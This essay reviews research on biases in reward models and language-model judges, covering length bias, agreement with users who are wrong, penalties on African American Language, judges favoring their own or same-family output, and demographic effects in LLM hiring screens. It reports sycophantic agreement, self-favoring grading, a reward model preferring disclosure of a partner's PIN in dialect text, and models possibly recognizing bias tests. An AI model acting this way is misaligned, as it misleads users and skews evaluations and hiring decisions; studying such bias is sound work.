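Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, count a preference for a longer answer as length bias only if its content is the same as or worse than the shorter answer's. In principle, this rule separates a preference for length itself from a preference for better content. To apply it, they change an answer's length while keeping its meaning and check whether the reward model's ranking reverses. If the ranking reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they count the original preference as biased.

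This test shows that length affects the score, but not why. A model that uses length as a clue to quality would also reverse close rankings in the test, even when the clue makes it more accurate on ordinary data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter ideal in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, which is that the reward should not respond at all to features like length. A model with imperfect judgment can lose accuracy by meeting that ideal.

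Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured that downside. They argue that the right weight for length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old may want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a short answer. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers, and divided the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones.

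| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length suppressed by rebalancing the data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Length suppressed by changing the model | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Weight on length adapted to the question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Suppressing length made the models worse at predicting people's choices, so part of the weight the ordinary model gave to length was justified. Adapting that weight to the question improved accuracy, but only by one percentage point. This gain suggests that the ordinary model applied a generalization that was roughly true of questions overall to questions where it was false. The split also exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of pair, because Bu and colleagues based it on the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers,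 not on the questions. Any model that favors longer answers, even with good reason, will do badly on pairs where people chose the shorter one.

Their comparison across topics avoids this problem. On Reddit questions about academia, cooking, baking and law, they lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The ordinary model relied heavily on length in every topic, even though the link between length and human ratings varied by topic. The adaptive model followed the human pattern more closely. Because the model's reliance on length and the link in human ratings were measured on different scales, the comparison shows that the ordinary model failed to adjust the weight it gave to length, but not how excessive that weight was.

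Math problems make it easier to hold quality fixed, because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on its length. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer and a correct one, then replaced the correct answer with a wordier version, which raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. The older DeBERTa model chose the correct answer about half the time when that answer was concise, but much more often when it was wordy. Several of the newer models had the opposite problem and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

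These newer models were trained on data that their developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, and the correction apparently went too far. Since padding is unrelated to whether a solution is correct, the penalty can't be an accurate inference. It could reflect a false belief that long solutions tend to be wrong, or a taste for brevity that outweighs correctness. Giving the reward model the verified answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

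A raw correlation between length and score can be misleading. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, penalized extra length in the math test, but its scores on ordinary responses rose with length (a correlation of 0.27). The longer responses presumably had other qualities that the model rewarded.

Markers can also correlate with each other. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A reward model that penalized length could therefore favor agreement in such conversations, even if it gave no weight to agreement itself.

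### Agreement with a user who is wrong

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with the user. They took questions on which each model already gave the correct option the highest score, then added a suggestion from the user that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
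| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The second column shows that something besides agreement affected the results. DeBERTa had ranked the correct answer first on every one of these questions, but when a user suggested that answer, the model chose it only 60% of the time. Adding any suggestion seems to have disrupted its ranking. AllenAI-Llama-8B fits the usual description of sycophancy better, since it almost always chose the user's answer when it was right and still chose it most of the time when it was wrong.

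A model can reasonably agree with a user who turns out to be wrong. Suppose it is choosing between two answers, its own evidence makes the first 60% likely to be correct, and users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time. If the user suggests the second answer, the probability that the first is correct falls to 27%, and the model should switch to the second. If the model's own evidence had made the first answer 95% likely, the probability would fall only to 83%, and the model should keep the first. If models agree with users because of accurate inference, they should therefore agree with wrong users less often as their own evidence gets stronger.

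The table can't show whether this happens, because it combines questions where the correct answer led narrowly with questions where it led by a wide margin. If the effect of agreement didn't fade, the cause could be a taste for agreement or an exaggerated belief in how often users are right. Such a taste could have come from raters who liked hearing their own views.

Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. People often hedge when they don't know, so a hedge can be evidence that an answer is wrong. Here the researchers added the hedge regardless of correctness, so it was uninformative. The drop could come from treating hedges as a sign of error, which works in ordinary text but fails in this test, or from penalizing hedges for their own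 sake.

### African American Language

Dialect is the marker closest to the cases economists had in mind, because it can reveal a speaker's likely race but not whether an answer is correct. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models score African American Language and what the researchers call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They used software rules to translate the texts into African American Language, changing the grammar and respelling words to reflect pronunciation.

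When both the prompt and the responses were in African American Language, all 17 reward models picked the better response less often than they did in mainstream English. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, reached 7 at most, and was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model favored a refusal in mainstream English, but favored revealing the PIN when the text was translated into African American Language.

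A fixed penalty on the dialect can't explain this loss of accuracy, because it would lower both responses' scores equally and leave their order unchanged. More likely, the models assess content less well in the dialect. Aigner and Cain described this situation, in which a test is less reliable for one group. Mire and colleagues suggest that this is partly because preference datasets contain little African American Language.

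Mire and colleagues also directly compared the mainstream and African American Language versions of each response. All 17 models gave the mainstream version a higher average score, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This looks more like a taste, possibly one that came from the raters. The paper cites earlier research in which tweets in African American Language were more likely to be labeled "offensive". But a false belief that the dialect signals a poor answer would have the same effect.

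Lower reliability could also contribute, but it should lower the scores of good answers and raise those of bad ones, whereas a taste would lower both. Comparing the gap for the better response in each pair with the gap for the worse one would help distinguish the two explanations.

Some of the gap may come from the translation itself, because only the African American Language version went through the software. RATE corrects for this kind of one-sided edit. Linguistics students who speak the dialect gave the respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model may treat an unnatural spelling as a typo.

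Results on human-written texts were mixed. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language with mainstream versions written by people. Six models favored the mainstream version by a statistically significant margin, nine favored African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts and didn't resemble an assistant's answers, so they are a weaker test of how a reward model behaves in normal use. But here the mainstream version was the translation, and this time more models scored it lower than higher. Translating each text into the other dialect and back would show how much of the gap comes from dialect and how much from translation.

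In the last comparison, reward models did not favor replies in the user's own dialect when the prompt was in African American Language. All 17 models still scored the mainstream reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. For most models, this gap was only slightly smaller than the gap for mainstream prompts, so the user's dialect made little difference. Training on these scores would push an assistant toward mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

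Some speakers of African American Language may prefer replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. If helpfulness includes giving users the kind of reply they want, a preference for mainstream replies could be partly accurate for these speakers, but wrong for others who would rather get an answer in their own dialect. The reward models probably didn't learn this preference from either group, because their training data contained so little of the dialect.

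## Language model judges that favor their own output

An LLM judge sometimes grades its own output, for instance when a developer uses one model both to answer test questions and to score the answers. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own output. The marker is authorship, and the judge's only evidence of it is usually the text itself, such as its phrasing or how it lays out an argument. A judge might favor its own answers simply because they are its own (Becker's nepotism), because they are better, because it makes the same mistakes when grading as when answering, or because it treats its own style as a sign of quality.

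### Recognition as the first suspect

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, and each model was then shown its own summary beside one by a person or another model. In one test it had to choose the better summary, and in another, the one it had written. All three tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy.

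When any two of these models compared their summaries, their average confidences in their own added up to more than 100%. They can't both be right about whose summaries are better, so better writing doesn't fully explain the preference. But two models with different standards for a good summary would also produce this result if each wrote to its own standard.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and both learned to do so more than 90% of the time. Across the differently trained versions, those that recognized their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. The researchers noted that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The most typical examples of a model's writing might be both the easiest for it to recognize and the ones it favors most.

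They also labeled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels on one set of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary falsely labeled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

### When the judge really is better

News summaries have no answer key, so it's hard to tell when a judge is wrong to favor its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

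When strong models favored their own answers, those answers were usually correct. Qwen2.5-72B's answer to a math problem was correct 96.6% of the time when it voted for itself. On the other two tasks, when Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B voted for their own answers, those answers were correct between 81% and 89% of the time. Models that were better at a task were generally also better at judging it.

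But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models did this more often than weaker ones on these two tests, though the trend was weaker in programming. The two results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge has the right answer in 950 of 1,000 pairs. If it votes for itself in 930 of those and in 43 of the other 50, then 96% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it favors itself in 86% of the cases it got wrong.

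Chen and colleagues call these wrong votes harmful self-preference, but they may have nothing to do with authorship. A model that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will probably make the same mistake when it grades, and so favor an answer of 54 over 56 no matter who wrote it. Its false belief is about arithmetic rather than about authors. Mistakes like this would also explain why wrong votes became less common when judges wrote out their reasoning first.

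### Swapping in an equally wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found a way to test for this. They start with a formula for a judge's bias toward itself:

bias = (1 − accuracy) · (unearned credit) − accuracy · (unrecognized merit)

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Unearned credit is the average probability that the judge votes for itself when its answer is worse. Unrecognized merit is the average probability that it votes against itself when its answer is better. The result equals the judge's average probability of voting for itself minus its accuracy.

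Suppose accuracy is 80%, unearned credit 60% and unrecognized merit 10%. The bias is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, or four percentage points. If unrecognized merit rose to 15%, the bias would be zero, although the judge would still choose its own answer in 60% of the cases where that answer was worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on unearned credit.

The judge might vote for other models' wrong answers just as often, so that 60% isn't evidence of favoritism by itself. For each question the judge got wrong, they therefore looked for other models that had also lost to the same rival answer. They had the judge compare one of those losing answers with the rival, and subtracted the probability that it voted for that answer from the probability that it voted for its own losing answer. Any surplus is how much more likely the judge is to vote for a wrong answer when the answer is its own.

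They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including the two above. The table gives their results for one family of judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The middle column is the difference between the other two.

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
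| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

In the last row, the largest judge voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%, and for other models' wrong answers with 42.7%. Only the 19.3-point difference can be due to whose answer it was, so the control accounts for 69% of the apparent self-preference (42.7 / 62.0). This row is based on only 50 wrong answers, but the difference is too large to be chance.

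Roytburg and colleagues describe their overall figure of 89.6% in two ways. In the abstract, it seems to refer to the self-preference that remains statistically significant. In the introduction, it is the share that the control explains, and the conclusion accordingly gives the remainder as 10.4%. Their results support the second reading, because the percentage reductions they list for each judge on each dataset average almost exactly 89.6% over the 50 combinations outside news summarization.

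So most of what earlier studies measured was judges accepting wrong answers from anyone. But a typical judge may keep more than a tenth of its self-preference, because the average includes judges that favored other models' wrong answers over their own, such as Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU (18.7% against 31.3%). These offset the judges that did favor their own wrong answers. In about half of the combinations, the remaining self-preference was still statistically significant.

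A judge might also prefer its own wrong answer because the other model's wrong answer is less convincing. To check, Roytburg and colleagues used only responses that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the math, programming and multiple-choice tasks, three of 11 judges still preferred their own version: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight had no such preference. A mistaken belief about the answer can't explain the preference in those three, because both responses give the same wrong answer. The cause must be in the reasoning or the wording.

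### Familiar style as evidence of quality

A surplus that survives this control could still reflect an inference rather than a taste. Suppose a judge can't tell from the content which of two answers is right, and only one of them is. It has learned that answers in its own style are right in 80% of such cases, and answers in another model's style in 60%, so it does best to use those figures as its forecasts. The control includes only cases where both models were wrong, so it will show a surplus of 20 points even though the judge has no preference for itself and is using a true generalization.

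A judge can score its own answer above an equally good one from another model, just as Phelps's employer gives different estimates to two equally skilled people from different groups. Roytburg and colleagues hold the true quality of the answers fixed, but a judge has to infer quality from what it can observe.

The statistical explanation fits the pattern in the table reasonably well. Larger models are right more often, so an answer that resembles theirs is more likely to be correct, and the surplus grows with size. A taste that grew stronger with size would also fit. Two tests could help separate the explanations: giving the judge the correct answer to see whether the surplus fades, or checking whether the surplus matches the actual difference in accuracy between the two styles.

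### Same answer, different judges

Another approach is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions submitted by practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by margins ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

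This method does not count a model as biased just for writing good answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also put its answers first more often than any other model's, and its measured bias was only 0.97 positions. However, the method doesn't remove mistakes that a model makes both as a doctor and as a judge. A model that mistakenly believes one drug is the best treatment will recommend it and then approve of the recommendation. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review of the answers, so the measured bias of 1.22 positions may combine medical opinions, stylistic preferences and actual favoritism.

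Some language model judges favor other models' answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between pairs of answers to everyday requests. Two other models had scored the answers in each pair within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favored themselves, nine favored others, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

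The subtraction can't remove general preferences for things like length and style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their baseline counts every pair of outside answers in both directions, so a judge's preference for longer answers cancels out of the baseline. What remains is about half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer when the order changes. A judge that prefers long answers will therefore still appear to favor itself if it writes long answers, and will appear to underrate its own work if it writes shorter answers than it prefers.

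### Judges from the same family

If style matters, judges should also favor models that write like them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each judge evaluated answers from another model in its own family and from models in other families, but never its own answers.

The obvious measure would have misled them. Yi judges gave answers from the Yi family 49.7% support, about what they gave the other families, which makes them look fair. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% and the others 46.0% on average, which makes them look very biased. But Qwen's answers were better. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers gives another picture:

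| Answers from | Support from judges in the same family | Average support from other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average family advantage was 6.7 points. (The Llama difference is 3.4 before rounding.) As a check, two human raters also judged quality. On the pairs where they agreed, the family advantage was essentially unchanged after accounting for their verdict.

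Awuni and colleagues then looked at familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and these probabilities measure how predictable the text is to the model. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to responses from their own family as to responses from other families. When the researchers added this measure to a statistical model of the verdicts, the coefficient for family fell by 61% but remained statistically significant.

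Awuni and colleagues do not call the 61% a causal share. Something else, such as similar training data, could make a related model's text both more predictable and more appealing. Even if familiarity does cause the votes, the discrimination could be statistical or taste-based. The judge might use predictability as a clue to quality, since errors and clumsy phrasing also make text less predictable, or it might reward predictability for its own sake. The 61% figure is weaker evidence than the mediation criterion asks for, because predictability isn't an estimate of quality. Awuni and colleagues suggest varying how predictable a response is while keeping its quality the same. That would show whether familiarity has an effect, but not whether the cause is taste or inference.

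Familiarity probably doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers judges that check answers against a list of criteria, and reports self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the texts each judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, although only 1.03 on health questions. In programming, it was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own, and lower for those it didn't identify. This gives new reason to suspect, as Panickssery and colleagues did, that judges favor their own output partly because they recognize it, but it is again unclear what causes what.

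### Labels without the writing

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the author label from the writing. They gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story, and asked each model to choose the 20 most useful. The same models then judged the selections on a seven-point scale. No model had written any of the text, so a judge couldn't favor its own prose. Each model's choices were still recognizable, and in 50.7% of cases a simple classifier could tell which of the ten had made a selection.

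With no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. The average self-preference was 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With all ten judges, it was 0.18 points, but this was no longer statistically significant once the analysis let self-preference differ between judges.

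They then described selections to the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by an average of 0.43 points compared with labeling it as another model's. The selection's true source had no detectable effect. Six judges gave higher scores than they had without labels when a selection was labeled as their own, and lower scores when it was labeled as another model's.

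This is clear evidence that a label can affect a judge, because the content was identical. It doesn't immediately show why, since a judge that usually makes better selections than its rivals could reasonably treat "your own" as good news. The scores without labels provide a check. Five judges had clearly rated their own selections differently from other models' selections:

| Judge | Own minus others, no labels | Labeled "own" minus labeled "other" |
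|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | +0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.65 |

For the first three judges, the label could be an accurate clue to how well a selection meets the judge's standards. Grok and Qwen raised the scores of selections labeled as theirs, even though their selections were worse than average by their own standards. An accurate inference from the label would have lowered those scores. The remaining explanations are an inflated belief about their own work or a taste for it.

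A second experiment gives weak evidence that belief is involved. Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. The self-label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. A general liking for one's own work should raise all three, so the result looks more like an assumption about what kind of proposals the judge produces. However, a judge might also rate any proposal it finds more novel as less feasible.

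Real names can instead reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the medical judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Saraf and others in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several judges and "Gemini" lowered them. A judge may therefore rate a competing answer higher when told that it came from a highly regarded model, which could offset any preference for its own name.

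### Human-written and model-written descriptions

The same questions arise when models choose between people's writing and other models' writing. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS*) modeled its experiments on correspondence audits of employers. Models chose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. On average, the models chose the item described by a language model more often than people did.

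The 2024 preprint *AI AI Bias* gives detailed results for 109 products from an online store and 100 scientific papers. Each pair contained a human's description and GPT-4's description of the same item, and the models were given each pair in both orders. The table shows how often each model chose GPT-4's description.

| Chooser | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
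| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Human research assistants | 28% | 60% |

The human figures are a little low by comparison, because people could answer that they had no preference, while most models had to choose. Among people who did choose, about 30% picked GPT-4's version for products and 65% for papers.

Llama and Mixtral favored GPT-4's descriptions at least as strongly as GPT-4 did, and GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's product descriptions more often than its own (89% against 74%), so this isn't self-preference in the narrow sense of a model favoring its own output. The models may share a preference for the way language models write, or GPT-4's descriptions may just be persuasive.

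Laurito and colleagues conclude that the models discriminated in the product experiment, but they leave the question open for the paper experiment. They asked for a choice between items, not between texts, so a model that chooses based on the prose is treating the prose as evidence about the item. They consider this inference irrational, which would make it inaccurate statistical discrimination in economists' terms. They also suggest a halo effect, in which model-written prose makes a model view whatever it describes more favorably, and that is closer to a taste. Comparing the models with humans can't show which explanation is right. The human choices are also a loose standard for what is rational, because they came from a small group of research assistants who were also choosing between descriptions of identical products and leaned toward the human-written ones. For papers, Laurito and colleagues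 note that an abstract's style may be a fair sample of how well the paper is written, and that GPT-4 may write better abstracts.

They acknowledge that models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice signs of quality that people miss. That can't explain the choices in these pairs, since both descriptions were of the same product, but favoring model-written prose might lead to better choices in a real market where better sellers write better advertisements. Researchers could test this by applying the fading and matching criteria to products of known quality, each described once by a person and once by a model.

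Self-preference may already affect job applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines what happens when applicants polish their résumés with language models and employers screen them with language models. A summary by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) reports that screening models may systematically prefer résumés generated by the same model. If they do, the applicant's choice of writing software becomes a marker. A screen that estimated job performance accurately would have a reason to use that marker only if people who chose that software tended to be better at the job.

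## Hiring screens that respond to race, gender and disability

Many audits of hiring screens test whether a candidate's race, gender or disability changes the decision, but few test whether taste or inference is responsible. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, tried to test both. They took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, removed names and other signs of gender, and made three versions of each, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female", and one with neither. Ten language models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé by score.

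Seven of the ten models ranked the male version significantly lower than the female one in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all three. The raw scores did not differ significantly for any model.

To look for the cause, the researchers randomly cut each résumé to about 10%, 40% and 60% of its content and fitted the line

gap = α + β · log(number of words)

The bias counts as statistical if β differs from zero, because the gap then depends on how much information the model has about the applicant. A gap that stays the same at every length counts as taste-based. By this test, eight of the ten models showed no statistical bias.

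### Why a constant gap is not always a taste

This test resembles the fading criterion, but it counts any change with length as statistical, including a gap that grows. The two models that *JobFair* classes as statistically biased moved in opposite directions. With natural logarithms, the reported lines give these gaps in rank, where a positive number favors the female version:

| Words in the résumé | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B |
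|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Claude's gap shrinks as résumés get longer, which is what Phelps's formula predicts for a belief about group averages. Llama's gap moves away from zero, which a belief about averages alone can't explain. *JobFair* also uses α to measure taste, but α is the gap for a one-word résumé, while taste in economics is the gap that remains when the evidence is complete.

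The constant gaps in eight models may not reflect taste either. The researchers required a p-value below 0.0005 because they ran about 100 tests. That is a sensible guard against false positives, but it also makes real changes easier to miss, and a gap with no detected change is counted as taste. Ranks can also hide a shrinking gap, since the female version keeps the same rank if its lead falls from three points to one. And deleting lines at random removes achievements along with information, so the shorter résumé may describe a weaker candidate.

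When the researchers varied how far the applicant lived from the job, or whether the applicant had worked in the past year, GPT-4o's gap clearly changed with length. The test can therefore detect some inferences in GPT-4o, which makes its failure to detect one for gender more informative.

### What post-training changes

Two of the same researchers later worked on a much larger study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. The team invented 100 candidates for each occupation, drawing their education, experience, grades and skills from public data on what the job requires. They then made eight versions of each résumé, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled, and stated these traits outright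 near the top.

Each model saw two candidates at a time and picked one, 70,800 times in all. Because the candidates also differed in qualifications, a regression could estimate how much weight the model gave to each qualification and each label. The table shows the results for the 20 post-trained models. The human figures come from a review of 169 correspondence experiments, which measured callbacks rather than choices between two people, so the comparison is loose.

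| Group | How often models chose its member over an otherwise equal candidate | Equivalent in education | Positive responses from human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (against men) | 53% | +12 months | 4% more |
| Black candidates (against White) | 52% | +8 months | 32% fewer |
| Disabled candidates (against non-disabled) | 48% | −6 months | 41% fewer |

In relative terms, the models chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Every post-trained model favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates. Disability lowered a candidate's chances with some models and raised them with others.

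For ten of the post-trained models, the researchers could also test the pre-trained version. In these pairs, post-training made the effects for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the disability penalty two and a half times as large. Wang, Shen and Thaler conclude that post-training amplifies the role of demographic identity.

Post-training made race, gender and disability labels change the decision more often. But the pre-trained models chose almost at random, and post-training also raised the weight on every qualification to between three and five times its earlier level. Becker measured a taste by what someone gives up for it, and by that measure much less changed. In the matched pairs, being a woman was worth 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years after. Being Black went from 0.9 years to 1.0, and the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9.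 When measured in experience, grades or skills, the advantages for women and Black candidates also grew, by roughly 10 to 50%, and the disability penalty also shrank.

Post-training did change where women have an advantage. The study's estimates for occupations with average pay and employment give the following values:

| Occupations | Value of being a woman before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
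| With the smallest share of women | About zero | 1.1 years of education |
| With the largest share of women | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |

The figures for pre-trained models could easily be off by half a year or more. Still, before post-training, the advantage went to the gender that already does most of the work in each job, as one would expect from a model that infers suitability from its training text. After post-training, women had an advantage in nearly every job. If the model were inferring job performance, the advantage would probably vary more between a nurse and a roofer, so it looks more like a taste.

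### Higher returns to skill

Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for statistical discrimination in two ways, first by testing whether the same qualification helps some groups more than others. In the post-trained models, an increase of one standard deviation in general skills raised the log odds of selection by 0.19 for a White man without a disability. (For small changes, adding 0.10 to the log odds raises the odds by about 10%.) Being a woman added 0.13 to this increase, being Black added 0.12, and having a disability added 0.14.

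In Phelps's formula, the return to a signal is its reliability, γ. Higher returns for women therefore mean the model treats a woman's skills as better evidence than a man's. This resembles Phelps's original assumption about black workers, which Aigner and Cain found implausible and reversed.

Higher returns might also arise because a credential is harder for some people to earn, as in the StackExchange experiment. That should apply at least as well to grades, but the models gave no group a higher return on grades or technology skills. The return on work experience was slightly higher for women and Black candidates and slightly lower for disabled candidates.

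A difference in reliability also can't explain the overall advantage. If men and women had the same average skill, their lines would cross at that average, but with an average advantage of 0.12 and an extra return of 0.13, the models' lines cross roughly one standard deviation below it. Something else has moved the whole line for women upward, which could be a belief that women are better on average or a taste.

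### When work experience is missing

The second test helps to choose between those two. Some of the invented candidates' résumés left out the work experience section, including the bullet points that would have revealed general skills. If a model favors women because it predicts that they are better on average, it should rely on that prediction more when a résumé gives less information, so women's advantage should be larger among these candidates.

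| Group | Effect on log odds with work experience | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.136 | +0.096 |
| Black candidates | +0.094 | +0.075 |
| Disabled candidates | −0.072 | −0.121 |

Women's advantage shrank instead but didn't disappear. The change for Black candidates is too small to distinguish from chance, although the matched pairs suggest that post-training moved it in the same direction. Under Phelps's formula, the numbers for women suggest a fixed bonus and a slightly lower expectation of women whose skills are unknown. The numbers for disabled candidates fit a low expectation, with or without a fixed penalty.

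A candidate with no experience is weaker as well as harder to judge, and the models heavily penalized such candidates whatever their group. If women gain more than men from strong credentials, they should also have less of an advantage when their credentials are weak, so the second test may partly repeat the first. A cleaner version would tell the model that the employer had withheld the experience section, so that its absence carried no information about the candidate.

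Neither mechanism explains why post-training made the disability penalty larger in log odds. The researchers calculate that the change in returns helped an average disabled candidate by 0.037 and the change in how models treat missing experience hurt by 0.015, which is a net gain. Yet the overall effect of post-training was a loss of 0.053. The remaining term is a fixed penalty of about 0.09, which falls just short of the usual standard of significance. It describes a candidate with no years of education or experience, so its size, like that of *JobFair*'s α, depends on an extrapolation.

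Wang, Shen and Thaler describe the patterns as consistent with statistical discrimination but leave open whether the models' beliefs are accurate. Their data can't settle this because the candidates are invented, so there is no job performance to check the beliefs against. The evidence for a fixed bonus for women is stronger, but even that bonus may not reflect a taste for women. A model may have inferred in training that its developers approve of choosing women and Black candidates, which would also produce a bonus that doesn't shrink with evidence about a candidate's skill. Real résumés rarely state an applicant's race, so some models may also have recognized the task as a test of bias.

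### Traces in the training data and inside the models

To explore why post-training might treat disability differently, Wang, Shen and Thaler examined the data behind Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data. They used language models to classify the 110,295 examples in the safety portion of its instruction data. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples with arguments for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

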